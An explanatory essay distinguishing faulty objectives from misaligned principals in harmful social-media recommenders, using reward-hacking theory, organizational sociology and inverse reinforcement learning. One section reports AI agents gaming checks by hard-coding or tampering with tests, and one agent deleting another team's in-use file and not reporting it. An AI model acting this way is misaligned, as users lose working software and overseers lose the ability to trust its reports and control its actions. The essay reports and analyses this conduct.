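# Harmful recommenders: telling a faulty objective from a misaligned principal

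## Two explanations for a harmful feed

A recommender is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or adverts each user of an online service sees. On a social network, it produces the feed, the list of posts a user scrolls through. Few users scroll to the end, so the order largely determines what they read.

Suppose that such a feed has filled up with angry posts. There are two possible explanations. The company may have set the software to raise some number, such as comments per day, believing that it tracked what the company wanted, when it actually tracked quarrels. That is a faulty objective: the system optimizes for something other than what its operator (the company, or the people in charge of it) wants. Or the company may be getting what it wants, because angry users stay longer and see more adverts, while their anger harms other people. That is a misaligned principal: the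 software works well, but the principal, meaning whoever the system is there to serve, has a harmful goal.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, illustrate both explanations with a man named Mark, who builds a recommender to maximise engagement, meaning users' visible behaviour (clicks, comments, shares, visits and time spent). The recommender increases political polarization. In one version, Mark finds this out and does not change course. In the other, he is dismayed. The code and the feed could be identical in both versions, so someone who studies only the feed cannot tell which explanation is correct. The difference matters because Mark will welcome a better metric if he is dismayed, but otherwise he already has the metric he wants.

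### How a recommender scores posts

X, formerly Twitter, released code for its For You feed on January 20, 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X exposes algorithm secrets*, and it makes a convenient example. The software first gathers candidates: posts from accounts that the user follows, and posts from the rest of the network. A model then predicts, for each candidate, how likely this user is to take each of a list of actions, such as liking the post, replying to it or blocking its author. xAI's *X algorithm*, the document that accompanies the code, describes the final score as a weighted combination of those predictions. That is, the software multiplies each predicted probability *p* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

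score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

According to codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, X's code combines 18 such probabilities and one further measure in a weighted sum. Four of the weights are negative, so a post loses points if it seems likely to get its author blocked. The code also has refinements, such as a rule that marks down repeated posts by one author, but the weighted sum largely determines a post's score.

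Changing a single weight can reverse the order of two posts. In an invented example, a like has weight 1, a reply has weight 10, and a click on "not interested" has weight −20. The model gives a calm post a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of "not interested", so its score is 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.18. An angry post has a 5% chance of a like, a 6% chance of a reply and a 1% chance of "not interested", so it scores 0.05 + 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.45 and ranks first. If the weight on replies is cut from 10 to 2, the calm post scores 0.10 and the angry one −0.03. The calm post now ranks first, although the predictions and the users' behavior are the same.

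People choose those weights and revise them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, which examines the formula Twitter released in 2023, notes that platforms adjust their weights often and that Twitter had already revised the published file once. The points Facebook gave to reactions, comments and shares in 2018 were the same kind of weights. X's 2026 documentation omits the exact values, as PPC Land points out in *X's algorithm source code drops*, so a reader can learn how the score is calculated but not what it favours.

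### Three gaps

Four quantities are in play, and letters help to keep them apart. Each one scores a way of running the feed.

- *W* is how well the feed serves the public, users included.
- *G* is how well it serves the operator's goal.
- *M* is the metric, the measured quantity that engineers build the system to raise. In the example above it is the weighted total of the likes, replies and "not interested" clicks that users really make.
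- *L* is the quantity that the trained system has in fact learned to raise.

A gap can open between any two neighbours. If the gap is between *W* and *G*, the operator wants something that is bad for the public, and the principal is misaligned. The other two gaps are faulty objectives. Between *G* and *M*, the operator has chosen a number that does not track what it wants. Between *M* and *L*, the system has failed to learn that number. A recommender ranks posts by predicted actions, and its predictions come from past behaviour and can be systematically wrong. For example, a model that has learned to predict replies to posts in capital letters will promote those posts whether or not the replies arrive.

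The system replaced a calm feed with an angry one, so *L* went up. By assumption the public is worse off, so *W* went down. The direction of change must therefore reverse somewhere between *L* and *W*, on the way through *M* and *G*. Leaving ties aside, this can happen in only four ways.

| *L* | *M* | *G* | *W* | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | up | down | Misaligned principal |
| up | up | down | down | Faulty objective: the metric fails the operator |
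| up | down | down | down | Faulty objective: the system has not learned the metric |
| up | down | up | down | Misaligned principal, with a bug that happens to suit the operator |

The case in the bottom row is odd but could easily occur. Suppose engineers set the feed to demote quarrels, the model mispredicts and promotes them anyway, and the managers notice that revenue has risen and leave the feed alone. An engineer who inspected the code would find a real fault, but the operator would still have the feed it wants.

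The table is a simplification. Operators usually want several things at once, such as revenue this quarter and a good reputation in five years, and an angry feed may increase revenue while hurting the company's reputation. People inside the company will then argue about whether *G* went up.

### Reward hacking

Machine learning researchers call much of what goes wrong between *G* and *M* reward hacking, which means scoring well on a metric in a way that defeats the purpose for which it was chosen. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that in such cases the system often optimises the objective exactly as its designers specified it. *L* and *M* may therefore match perfectly even though *M* does not match the designers' intention. The survey also distinguishes scoring rules that reward the wrong thing from glitches that let a system skip the task, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy. An angry feed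 is mostly the result of a bad scoring rule, because quarrels produce replies without any glitch.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. A policy, written π, is a complete rule for what a system does in each situation, and *J*(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. Two ways of assigning reward, numbered 1 and 2, are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

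*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In words, switching from π to π′ raises one total and lowers the other.

Their example is a robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards the robot for only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms earns the robot more than another while being worth less to the owner. But if the owner rewards it for only the attic, the robot can earn more by doing work that is worth less. Cleaning just the attic earns it 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms earns it nothing and is worth 2. Leaving things out of a metric is therefore sometimes safe, but it is hard to tell by looking when it is.

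The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. So for practically any engagement metric, some conceivable feed would raise the metric and hurt the operator. Pointing this out about a particular company establishes nothing unless one shows that the feed it actually ran did both. A long record of success doesn't prove that a metric is sound, either. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward at first rose with the proxy (the metric standing in for it), then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. If feeds behave likewise, a metric can help a company at first and hurt it once engineers have optimised hard enough.

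The definition is also symmetric, so whoever applies it has to decide which of the two rewards is the true one. If they choose *W*, a company that profits from outrage counts as a case of reward hacking, even though its system does just what the company wants. The term would then cover both diagnoses and could not distinguish them. It is better to base the true reward on the purpose of whoever chose the metric. Reward hacking then concerns the gap between *G* and *M*, and is one kind of faulty objective.

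### When nobody wants the result

AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, are a clearer example of a faulty objective than any feed. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work, or tamper with the tests. It is hard to think of anyone who gains from this, since the user wanted working software and the developer presumably wanted to sell a model that writes it.

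Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of all.

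The individual figures are rough. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%. It also describes an incident in which an agent assigned to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent had freed the space, but in a way that neither team could have wanted.

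Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Google is unlikely to have wanted one model to cheat and another to work honestly, so a model's rate is a poor guide to what its developer wanted. That inference would weaken if a developer knew of a high rate, had an easy fix and left the model unchanged for years. People would then start to ask what the developer wanted. With feeds, they ask this from the beginning because somebody may be making money from the anger.

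### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit wrote their two stories about Mark to illustrate a general distinction. A system has *direct alignment* when its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects other people. It has *social alignment* when its goals are consistent with society's, including the welfare of everyone it affects. In the letters above, direct alignment depends on how well *L* matches *G*, and social alignment depends on how well *L* matches *W*.

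A faulty objective is therefore a failure of direct alignment, while a misaligned principal has a system that is directly aligned but not socially aligned. Social misalignment alone doesn't show that the principal is misaligned, because the dismayed Mark's feed also polarises people and so lacks both kinds of alignment.

Korinek and Balwit break direct alignment into three steps: the operator works out what it wants, the operator conveys this to the system, and the system acts on it. Failures in the first two steps cause the gap between *G* and *M*, and failures in the third cause the gap between *M* and *L*. Korinek and Balwit place the dismayed Mark's error in the first step, because he asked for engagement without considering what else he cared about.

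The gap between *W* and *G* comes instead from what economists call externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who have not agreed to them. An operator that cared about everyone else as much as about itself would have no such gap, but few operators care that much. Social alignment requires an operator only to strike the balance of benefit and harm that society would choose, which may leave some externalities in place. This makes *W* hard to determine when society has no settled choice, as is often the case. To deal with this, Korinek and Balwit count a system as socially misaligned only where it goes against preferences on which people generally agree. Nearly everyone would rank a feed that provokes violence below one that does not, but there is no such agreement on how much political quarrelling is too much, so an operator accused of profiting from quarrels may plausibly reply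 that *W* has not gone down.

Several writers think that alignment research has focused too much on operators. Jonker (2023) argues that current AI safety research has left out social alignment. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) proposes asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost, instead of whether it is aligned.

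### Whose goal counts

The operator is only one of several parties with a claim to be a recommender's principal. Users have a claim because the feed is supposedly a service to them, and Skalse and colleagues write of aligning systems with their users' intentions. Advertisers pay for the feed. Shareholders own the company, and on the usual economic account they are the principals and the executives are their agents. The executives have the authority to approve the weights.

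The same facts about a harmful feed can support either explanation, depending on who counts as the principal. For example, a company may profit from a feed that its users regret. If the users are the principal, the system is failing them and has a faulty objective. If the company is the principal, the system is serving it well and the principal is misaligned.

The operator is the sensible default choice of principal. In Korinek and Balwit's usage, the principal is whoever delegates the task, and the operator is the entity that creates, runs and controls the system. Users did not set the recommender's task and cannot change its weights. Advertisers and shareholders can seek a different feed only by pressing the operator. Korinek and Balwit concede that different parties may create, run and control the system, and where owners and executives disagree, one has to specify whose goal *G* is. *G*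 stands for a company's operative goal, which is what its decisions show it is trying to achieve. A mission statement is not enough to establish *G*, because it gives only the stated goal, which is what the company says it is trying to achieve.

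## How organizations come to pursue goals they did not set out with

A company's stated goal may differ from its operative goal because somebody lied, but the two can also diverge over several years while everyone involved means well. Sociologists call this *goal displacement*, in which an organization's means, or the measures it uses to check its progress, replace its original goal. Displacement can change *G*, the operative goal, so a diagnosis that was right when a company launched its feed may be wrong five years later.

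### Parties and rulebooks

The oldest account concerns socialist parties. In *Oligarchy*, extracts from a book first published in 1911, Michels (1966) argues that ten thousand members cannot meet regularly or settle disputes together, so they appoint delegates. At first the delegates have very little freedom. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a representative needed written authority, signed by every member, before negotiating over wages. But as the work becomes more technical, the party begins to train specialists. A party school opened in Berlin in 1906. Of the 141 students Michels counts for 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to return to manual labour. The officials now have careers to protect, and the members who are supposed to supervise them see only summary reports.

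Michels sums up the result as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." That is a claim about who rules, and the party's goal changes only if the rulers want something different from the members. According to the encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, this happened in the German Social Democratic Party, whose small elite came to treat the party as an end in itself instead of a means to revolution. They probably feared a failed uprising, which could have cost them the party and their jobs.

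Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) points out that Michels had belonged to the party from 1902 to 1907, and another encyclopedia entry, *Michels, Robert*, traces his descriptions of orators and congresses largely to his own experience. He was well informed but hardly neutral. The Jacobin essay accepts that professional officials tend to take over large parties, but not his theory as it stands. Michels seems to have found a tendency, which he called a law. Organizations also don't always put survival ahead of their original goals. The leaders of the Townsend organization, a declining American pressure group for older people, let it turn from political action to recreation. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, by contrast, kept to its cause after the defeat of Prohibition and did not return to the broader welfare work that might have revived it.

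Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, which reprints an essay of 1940, describes a kind of displacement from which nobody need profit. It happens in four steps:

1. An office needs its officials to act predictably, so it teaches them devotion to the rules. To be safe, it instils more devotion than the work strictly needs, much as an engineer adds a margin of strength to a bridge.
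2. The officials' loyalty moves from the purpose of the rules to the rules themselves.
3. A case comes up that the authors of the rules did not foresee, and the officials cannot easily adapt.
4. The same habits that make the office efficient in general make it fail in this case.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalization bureau ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone on an American-flagged ship as a member of an American expedition. Merton thinks vested interests explain only part of such behaviour, and gives more weight to officials' pride in their craft.

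The example is less clear than Merton suggests. The bureau explained that treating the expedition's base as American soil would mean taking a position on an international question outside its authority. Officials who apply a rule in an apparently absurd case sometimes have a good reason.

If Merton's reading is right, the bureau is a human version of a faulty objective. Its heads presumably wanted people like Balchen to become citizens, but their own procedures prevented it. Michels's party is an example of a misaligned principal, because the organization worked well for the leaders who ran it, at the members' expense.

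### Vague goals

*Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals* (Warner and Havens, 1968) connects displacement with intangible goals. Facebook shows why the two might go together. In 2012, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it hoped to strengthen how people relate to each other. No quarterly report can show whether it has done so. But a manager deciding which team gets more engineers needs some sign of progress, and comments are easy to count. Once the decision depends on comments, teams will compete to get more of them, and a team that gives up comments for the sake of people's relationships will have no measured progress to report.

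The vagueness also hides the change. Anyone can say that more comments mean stronger relationships, and nobody can prove otherwise. A charity that sets out to vaccinate every child in a district would find it much harder to hide a change in its goal, because people can count the children it has missed.

Charles Perrow argued in 1961 that understanding an organization's behaviour requires a close look at its *operative goals*, the goals reflected in its operating policies. He contrasted these with *official goals*, another name for stated goals. UNC's *SOCI110 Module 2*, a set of university course notes, likens official goals to ideologies. The vagueness of official goals can help avoid opposition. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, gives the example of a politician who declares that all Americans are entitled to health care, a goal hardly anyone will object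 to. The operative version has to specify where the money will come from and which other goals will suffer, and voters tend to punish candidates who discuss this frankly.

Perrow also proposed an explanation for operative goals. An organization's technology and stage of growth make one task the most critical, whether that is raising capital, winning legitimacy, finding skills or coordinating the work. The people who handle that task gain power, and their concerns shape what the organization does. Perrow's main illustration was the voluntary hospital. In one general hospital, control passed from the trustees to the doctors and then to the administrators. As this happened, its policies shifted from serving poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class patients, Jewish or not, and it gave more weight to research relative to teaching. Its official goals changed only gradually and did not reflect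 most of these changes.

### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Kerr's 1975 paper collects cases in which people reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. One concerns a large American insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained when they received too little but often kept quiet when they received too much. Doctors' statements frequently left it unclear which of two procedures a surgeon had performed, and writing to ask would have lowered the staff's score on another measure, the percentage of claims paid within two days. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

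The company's pay rises did not correct this. An outstanding worker got 5%, nearly everyone else got 4%, and a grossly negligent worker got 3%. But anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise. Excellent work was therefore worth one percentage point, while good attendance was worth four or five. Kerr remarks that the company got attendance instead of the performance it hoped for.

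Kerr lists four causes of such follies. Managers' fascination with an "objective" criterion best fits the complaint count. They look for simple numbers to reward, which may work where the job is highly predictable but is likely to cause goal displacement elsewhere. Two others are an overemphasis on highly visible behaviour and a concern for morality or fairness over efficiency. The fourth is hypocrisy, where the people giving the reward may be getting what they want, whatever they claim to want.

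Kerr's example of hypocrisy is the election of judges. In many American jurisdictions, defence lawyers provide most of the money for judges' campaigns, while the law bars prosecutors from contributing. The candidates still promise to be tough on crime. If they turn out lenient, the lawyers who funded them have little reason to complain. The example conveys the general idea, but it is imperfect because the people who pay are not the ones who make the promise, and Kerr gives no figures on sentencing.

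A fascination with objective criteria creates a gap between *G* and *M*, so the organization has a faulty objective. Hypocrisy hides a gap between *W* and *G*, which means the organization has a misaligned principal.

An observer may not be able to tell from the staff's behaviour which cause is at work. Suppose the insurer had a contract under which employers reimbursed every claim and added a percentage as its fee. Each overpayment would then have increased the insurer's income. The staff could have followed the same informal rule while the managers went on praising accuracy. Kerr advises managers who are unhappy with their employees' behaviour to find out what they are really rewarding, and expects them to be surprised. The managers in this example would not be surprised, because they would already know that overpayments raised the insurer's income.

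### Two tasks, one of them measured

Most of Kerr's evidence is anecdotal, but economists have a formal account of why misdirected rewards should be common. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model in 1991. In it, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of some better than others. The more the worker does of one task, the more burdensome the others become. If the employer can measure only one of two tasks, a strong reward for that task draws effort away from the other.

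Consider a team with two jobs. It tries to get users to comment, which the company can count, and it tries to keep conversations civil, which the company cannot. With no bonus, the team spends four hours a day on each. Suppose that each job is useless without the other, so that the value of the team's work is the product of the two numbers of hours: 4 × 4 = 16. The company then introduces a bonus for comments. Each one-step increase in the bonus, *b*, leads the team to spend two more hours on comments. It takes one of these hours from civility and works the other as overtime. The value of the team's work, *V*, is then

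*V* = (4 + 2*b*)(4 − *b*).

| Bonus *b* | Hours on comments | Hours on civility | Value *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps the company, leaving aside its cost, because the team does more work and civility suffers only a little. Larger bonuses do more harm than good. With the largest bonus, the team spends three times as long on comments as it did at the start, and its work is worth nothing. A manager who saw only the comments would think every increase had been a success. The experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite followed the same pattern.

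An employer in this position may do better to pay a flat wage than to reward the part of the job it can count. But this depends on the tasks competing with each other. If keeping conversations civil made it easier to attract comments, a bonus for comments could increase both civility and the number of comments.

A recommender is likely to be worse than the team in this respect. Even with no bonus, the team spent four hours a day on civility, perhaps out of pride in its work. Software built only to increase comments will preserve civility only to the extent that civility increases comments.

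The model takes the employer's goal as given. It can therefore describe Kerr's insurer, but not Michels's party, where the goal itself changed.

### Meta's three goals

In 2024, researchers at Stanford and Northeastern examined how Meta, Facebook's parent company, justifies what it does. They reviewed its public material from 2010 onwards, including blog posts, interviews with employees, technical papers and the registration document for its 2012 share sale, as well as internal research leaked to the press. They then looked more briefly at TikTok, Reddit and X.

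They found three competing "logics", each of which combines a goal with ways of measuring it and a particular picture of the user:

- **Engagement.** Users are an audience for advertisers and a source of data. Success means more daily users, more interactions and more revenue. Meta mostly uses this language with advertisers and investors.
- **Public debate.** Users are citizens who need accurate information. This logic lies behind Meta's partnerships with fact-checkers and a 2020 campaign to help 4 million Americans register to vote.
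- **Wellbeing.** Users are people with psychological and physical needs. Meta appealed to this logic when it gave more prominence to posts by friends and family, and when it let Instagram users hide the number of likes on a post.

The researchers conclude that when these goals conflict, the company usually puts engagement first. Their main evidence is a few episodes from its internal records in which executives rejected protective changes that would have reduced use. They also describe Instagram's test of hiding likes, which did not improve teenagers' experience. The company released the change anyway, and participants in an internal discussion predicted that the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared about its users.

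The researchers compare this to what sociologists call *decoupling*, in which an organization satisfies outside critics with statements and special departments while its core work continues as before. More hopefully, they add that these departments hire people with different convictions, who may change the company from within.

"Usually" is a strong word for this evidence, much of which comes from files that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. Such a collection probably contains more of the safety teams' defeats than of their routine successes. The researchers say corporate secrecy hides most of these disputes. The episodes are still informative because in each one executives had to choose between two of the company's professed goals.

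### Can a divided company have a goal?

If a company's departments have different goals, the company itself may seem to have none. Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, bureaucracies and clans*, suspects, as the organization theorist Herbert Simon did, that people within an organization rarely share an understanding of its goals. If there is no company goal *G*, a recommender can neither serve nor fail it, and both diagnoses are meaningless.

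A small example shows that this could happen. Three executives vote on an angry feed, a mixed feed and a calm feed, and they rank them as follows, best first:

- Executive A: angry, mixed, calm.
- Executive B: mixed, calm, angry.
- Executive C: calm, angry, mixed.

Two of the three executives prefer an angry feed to a mixed one, two prefer a mixed feed to a calm one, and two prefer a calm feed to an angry one. Each executive has a clear order of preference, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so nobody can say which feed the group wants most.

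However, someone in a company usually has the authority to decide such matters, so they are rarely settled by majority vote. In a passage reproduced on the website Quotewise, Perrow writes that the dominant group will shape the operative goals. A company can therefore have an operative goal that many of its employees reject. *G* also doesn't have to cover everything the company does. Diagnosing a harmful feed only requires knowing how the people in charge rank that feed against the alternatives. If Meta's executives regularly choose engagement over wellbeing, their decisions provide such a ranking, even if the wellbeing team disagrees with them.

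The objection is stronger when the company decides inconsistently, favoring wellbeing one month and engagement the next in a similar case. *G* then has no settled direction, and it is better to diagnose individual decisions than the company as a whole.

Whether an organization's goal has changed also depends on how broadly the goal is described. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity, once worked only on polio and later took on other diseases. Its goal changed if it had been to defeat polio, but only the means changed if the goal was medical research or keeping its executives in their posts. Similarly, one could say that a company wants comments, or that it wants good conversations and uses comments to measure them. The difference matters in practice when the two conflict. If the people in charge would give up some comments to get better conversations, they are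 still treating comments as a proxy.

### When the metric becomes the goal

This answer can change over time. Suppose a company wants friends to have good conversations and uses the number of comments as its metric. Quarrels attract comments, so the recommender promotes quarrels. The managers do not realize this and would be dismayed if they did. *M* has gone up and *G* has gone down, so the company has a faulty objective.

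Over the next few years, the company gives every team a target for comments, promotes the managers who meet their targets and bases its revenue forecasts on the totals. Some of the people who cared most about conversations leave, and others stop arguing. Eventually the people in charge judge a feed by its comments alone, and would reject a change that improved conversations if it reduced comments. In Merton's phrase, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value." *G* now goes up whenever *M* does. The diagnosis is now a misaligned principal, even though the weights, the feed and the harm to the public may all be the same as in the first year.

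Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score may have gone through a change of this kind. Facebook adopted it in 2018 in the name of wellbeing, and by the time of the 2021 leak it guided most of the company's teams.

An organization's goal can change in this way without hypocrisy. Managers who have spent years raising the number of comments may sincerely believe they are still working for better conversations, unlike Kerr's hypocrites, who know what they want and deny it. Because the shift is gradual, the managers may never have had to choose between the two goals, and asking them what they want may not reveal that the goal has changed.

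## What evidence can tell the two explanations apart

If managers cannot reliably report their own goal, researchers can try to infer it from what the company does. Computer scientists have studied this kind of problem since at least 2000, under the name *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers give a system a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and the system learns how to behave. In the inverse problem, a researcher tries to infer the reward function from the behaviour. The results suggest that it is hard to infer a company's goal from its feed.

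### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the basic difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even if the researcher sees all of that behaviour and the agent makes no mistakes. Some of these reward functions are trivial. If the reward is always zero, for example, anything the agent does is optimal. Others differ only in their units, like a price in dollars and the same price in cents. The troublesome ones represent different goals that lead to the same actions.

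*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) illustrates this with an agent in a maze. Wherever it starts, the agent takes a shortest route to a square marked *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, though less, and pass through *y* whenever that adds no distance. Moving the walls can settle which is true, whereas watching the agent for longer in the same maze cannot. In one rearranged maze, its route shows that it does value *y*. In another, it prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, which roughly indicates how much less it values *y*.

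Amin and Singh prove that a researcher who can rearrange the environment at will needs only a few experiments to recover an agent's reward function, apart from its units, as precisely as desired. The exception is an agent that is indifferent to everything. For agents whose choices are partly random, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that it is enough to watch an agent pursue the same goal with two different degrees of patience, or in sufficiently different environments.

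The useful evidence comes from occasions when something changed and the possible goals would have led to different decisions. An outsider who scrolls for a year through a feed whose weights stay the same gathers only more observations of the same situation.

### Goals and competence

Amin and Singh assume that the agent always does what is best for its goal, but companies do not always do so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens if the observer doesn't know how competent the agent is. They describe an agent as a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skill, bias and confusion. The observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to infer both *p* and *R* from it.

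We can't tell the two explanations apart without further assumptions, because any behaviour is consistent with any goal, given some way of turning goals into actions. A company with an angry feed may want anger and be good at producing it, or it may want calm and be very bad at producing it. Observing the company in new environments doesn't necessarily help, since it could be very bad at producing calm there too.

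One might reply that the simplest explanation is the most likely. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write the explanation out. By that measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The agent has no goal, and its planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The agent's goal at each moment is to do exactly what it did.
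- The agent's goal at each moment is to avoid doing what it did, and it always picks the worst action available.

A sensible explanation has to describe the agent's real biases, which probably takes a longer program. It also has an opposite that is about equally simple, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer one to the other. The opposite explanation reverses both the goal and the planner, which then pursues the worst outcome instead of the best. The two changes cancel out, and the behaviour stays the same. A company that competently seeks more visits therefore behaves exactly like one that wants fewer visits but always chooses the actions that serve that goal worst.

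These results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, and "reasonable" has no agreed definition. The argument that sensible explanations need longer programs is also mostly informal. Still, nobody believes in the perverse company, and it is hard to avoid concluding that the reason for rejecting it doesn't come from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong, because people often agree about one another's goals.

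In arguments about feeds, assumptions about executives' competence or motives can decide the diagnosis in advance. Someone who assumes executives are competent will think they intended every lasting harm. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against this inference, because an agent that misses an achievable goal may not have wanted to miss it. Someone who assumes executives mean well will attribute every harm to a mistake. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments in which a wrong model of how people choose led to large errors about what they wanted, and a better model reduced those errors.

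Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that many papers on recommenders assume that the content users are most likely to engage with is the content they find most rewarding. A company that makes this assumption will conclude that people who reply to angry posts want more of them.

Diagnosing an operator therefore requires evidence about its competence as well as its conduct. Much of that competence is knowledge, meaning what the people in charge believed the feed was doing and when they believed it. This is easier to study in companies than in agents in mazes, because employees write memos that can record what they believed.

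### Two operators and one experiment

In an invented example, Yara and Wes run rival social networks. Yara wants people who join to still be using her network a year later, and she thinks comments predict this well. Wes wants as many visits as possible this week, and people who comment come back to see the replies. Both boost posts that attract comments, and both recommenders put the same angry post first. Both would also tell a journalist that they are building a community.

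Each of them then runs the same experiment. For a year, engineers remove the boost for a random group of users. That group sees fewer quarrels than everyone else. Its weekly visits fall by 1%, but the share of users who stay for the year does not change.

Yara's and Wes's feeds were identical until the experiment gave them reasons to decide differently. Yara adopts the change because the boost was not keeping her users, so she had been putting up with the quarrels for nothing. Her objective was faulty. Wes rejects the change because the boost was bringing him the visits he wanted. If the quarrels harm the public, he is a misaligned principal.

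Yara's decision is limited evidence of what she wants, because she gave up nothing she cared about. It shows that she does not want quarrels for their own sake, but not how much she would give up to end them. If the change had also lost her 1% of her users each year, she might have kept the boost despite the quarrels. An observer who knew only about the lost visits would wrongly conclude that she had sacrificed something that mattered to her.

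### The response test and the cost test

The *response test* and the *cost test* work best together. The first is to check what the decision-makers did once they learned of the harm. Korinek and Balwit's two versions of Mark differ in exactly this respect. The second is to check whether the operator would have had to give up something it cares about to remove the harm.

| | Operator removed the harm | Operator kept the harm |
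|---|---|---|
| **Removal cost the operator little** | Faulty objective, but no sign of what the operator would sacrifice | Unclear: neglect, disbelief or some other motive |
| **Removal cost the operator a lot** | Faulty objective, and strong evidence that the operator cares about the public | Misaligned principal |

The response test works only if the decision-makers knew of the harm, believed the evidence and had a workable alternative. An analyst's warning is evidence about the person who approves the weights only if it reached that person.

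The cost test depends on what the operator counts as a loss, and losing 1% of weekly visits matters to Wes but not to Yara. A record of the decision may show which losses mattered to the operator. For example, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) quotes a 2020 memo saying that Mark Zuckerberg would not launch one fix if it involved a "material tradeoff" with Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) score.

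A costly change can also become profitable over time. In testimony transcribed in UK Parliament's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's files, said that sessions 1% shorter mean 1% less revenue. But she also described company research in which people who had worse experiences, for instance with hate speech, were less likely to stay. If she was right on both points, a calmer feed loses money at first and may earn it back later. An executive who rejects it might not care about the public, or might have a faulty objective, wanting long-run profit but relying on the wrong metric.

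### Launches and bonuses

The metric an operator uses to decide whether to launch a change helps to establish what the operator considers a bad result. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes Facebook's procedure, drawing on Krishna Gade, who managed news feed engineering from 2016 to 2018. A team trains a new model, tests it on a small share of users and measures the effect on likes, comments and shares. If engagement falls too far, the team discards the model.

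A rule that rejects changes when they reduce engagement too much is good evidence of a company's operative goal, because it governs routine decisions, which executives make without an audience in mind. The threshold matters, since a company that will accept losing 2% of its comments for a calmer feed has a different goal from one that will accept no loss. Hao does not give Facebook's threshold.

The other question is which metric sets staff bonuses. The evidence about Facebook is confusing. Before 2019, according to The Irish Times, the company judged employees partly on their contributions to user growth, revenue and efficiency. It then announced new criteria, including progress on social issues such as misinformation. Lev-Ram (2019), in *Facebook's Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on 'Social' Progress*, reported that the change affected nearly 36,000 employees.

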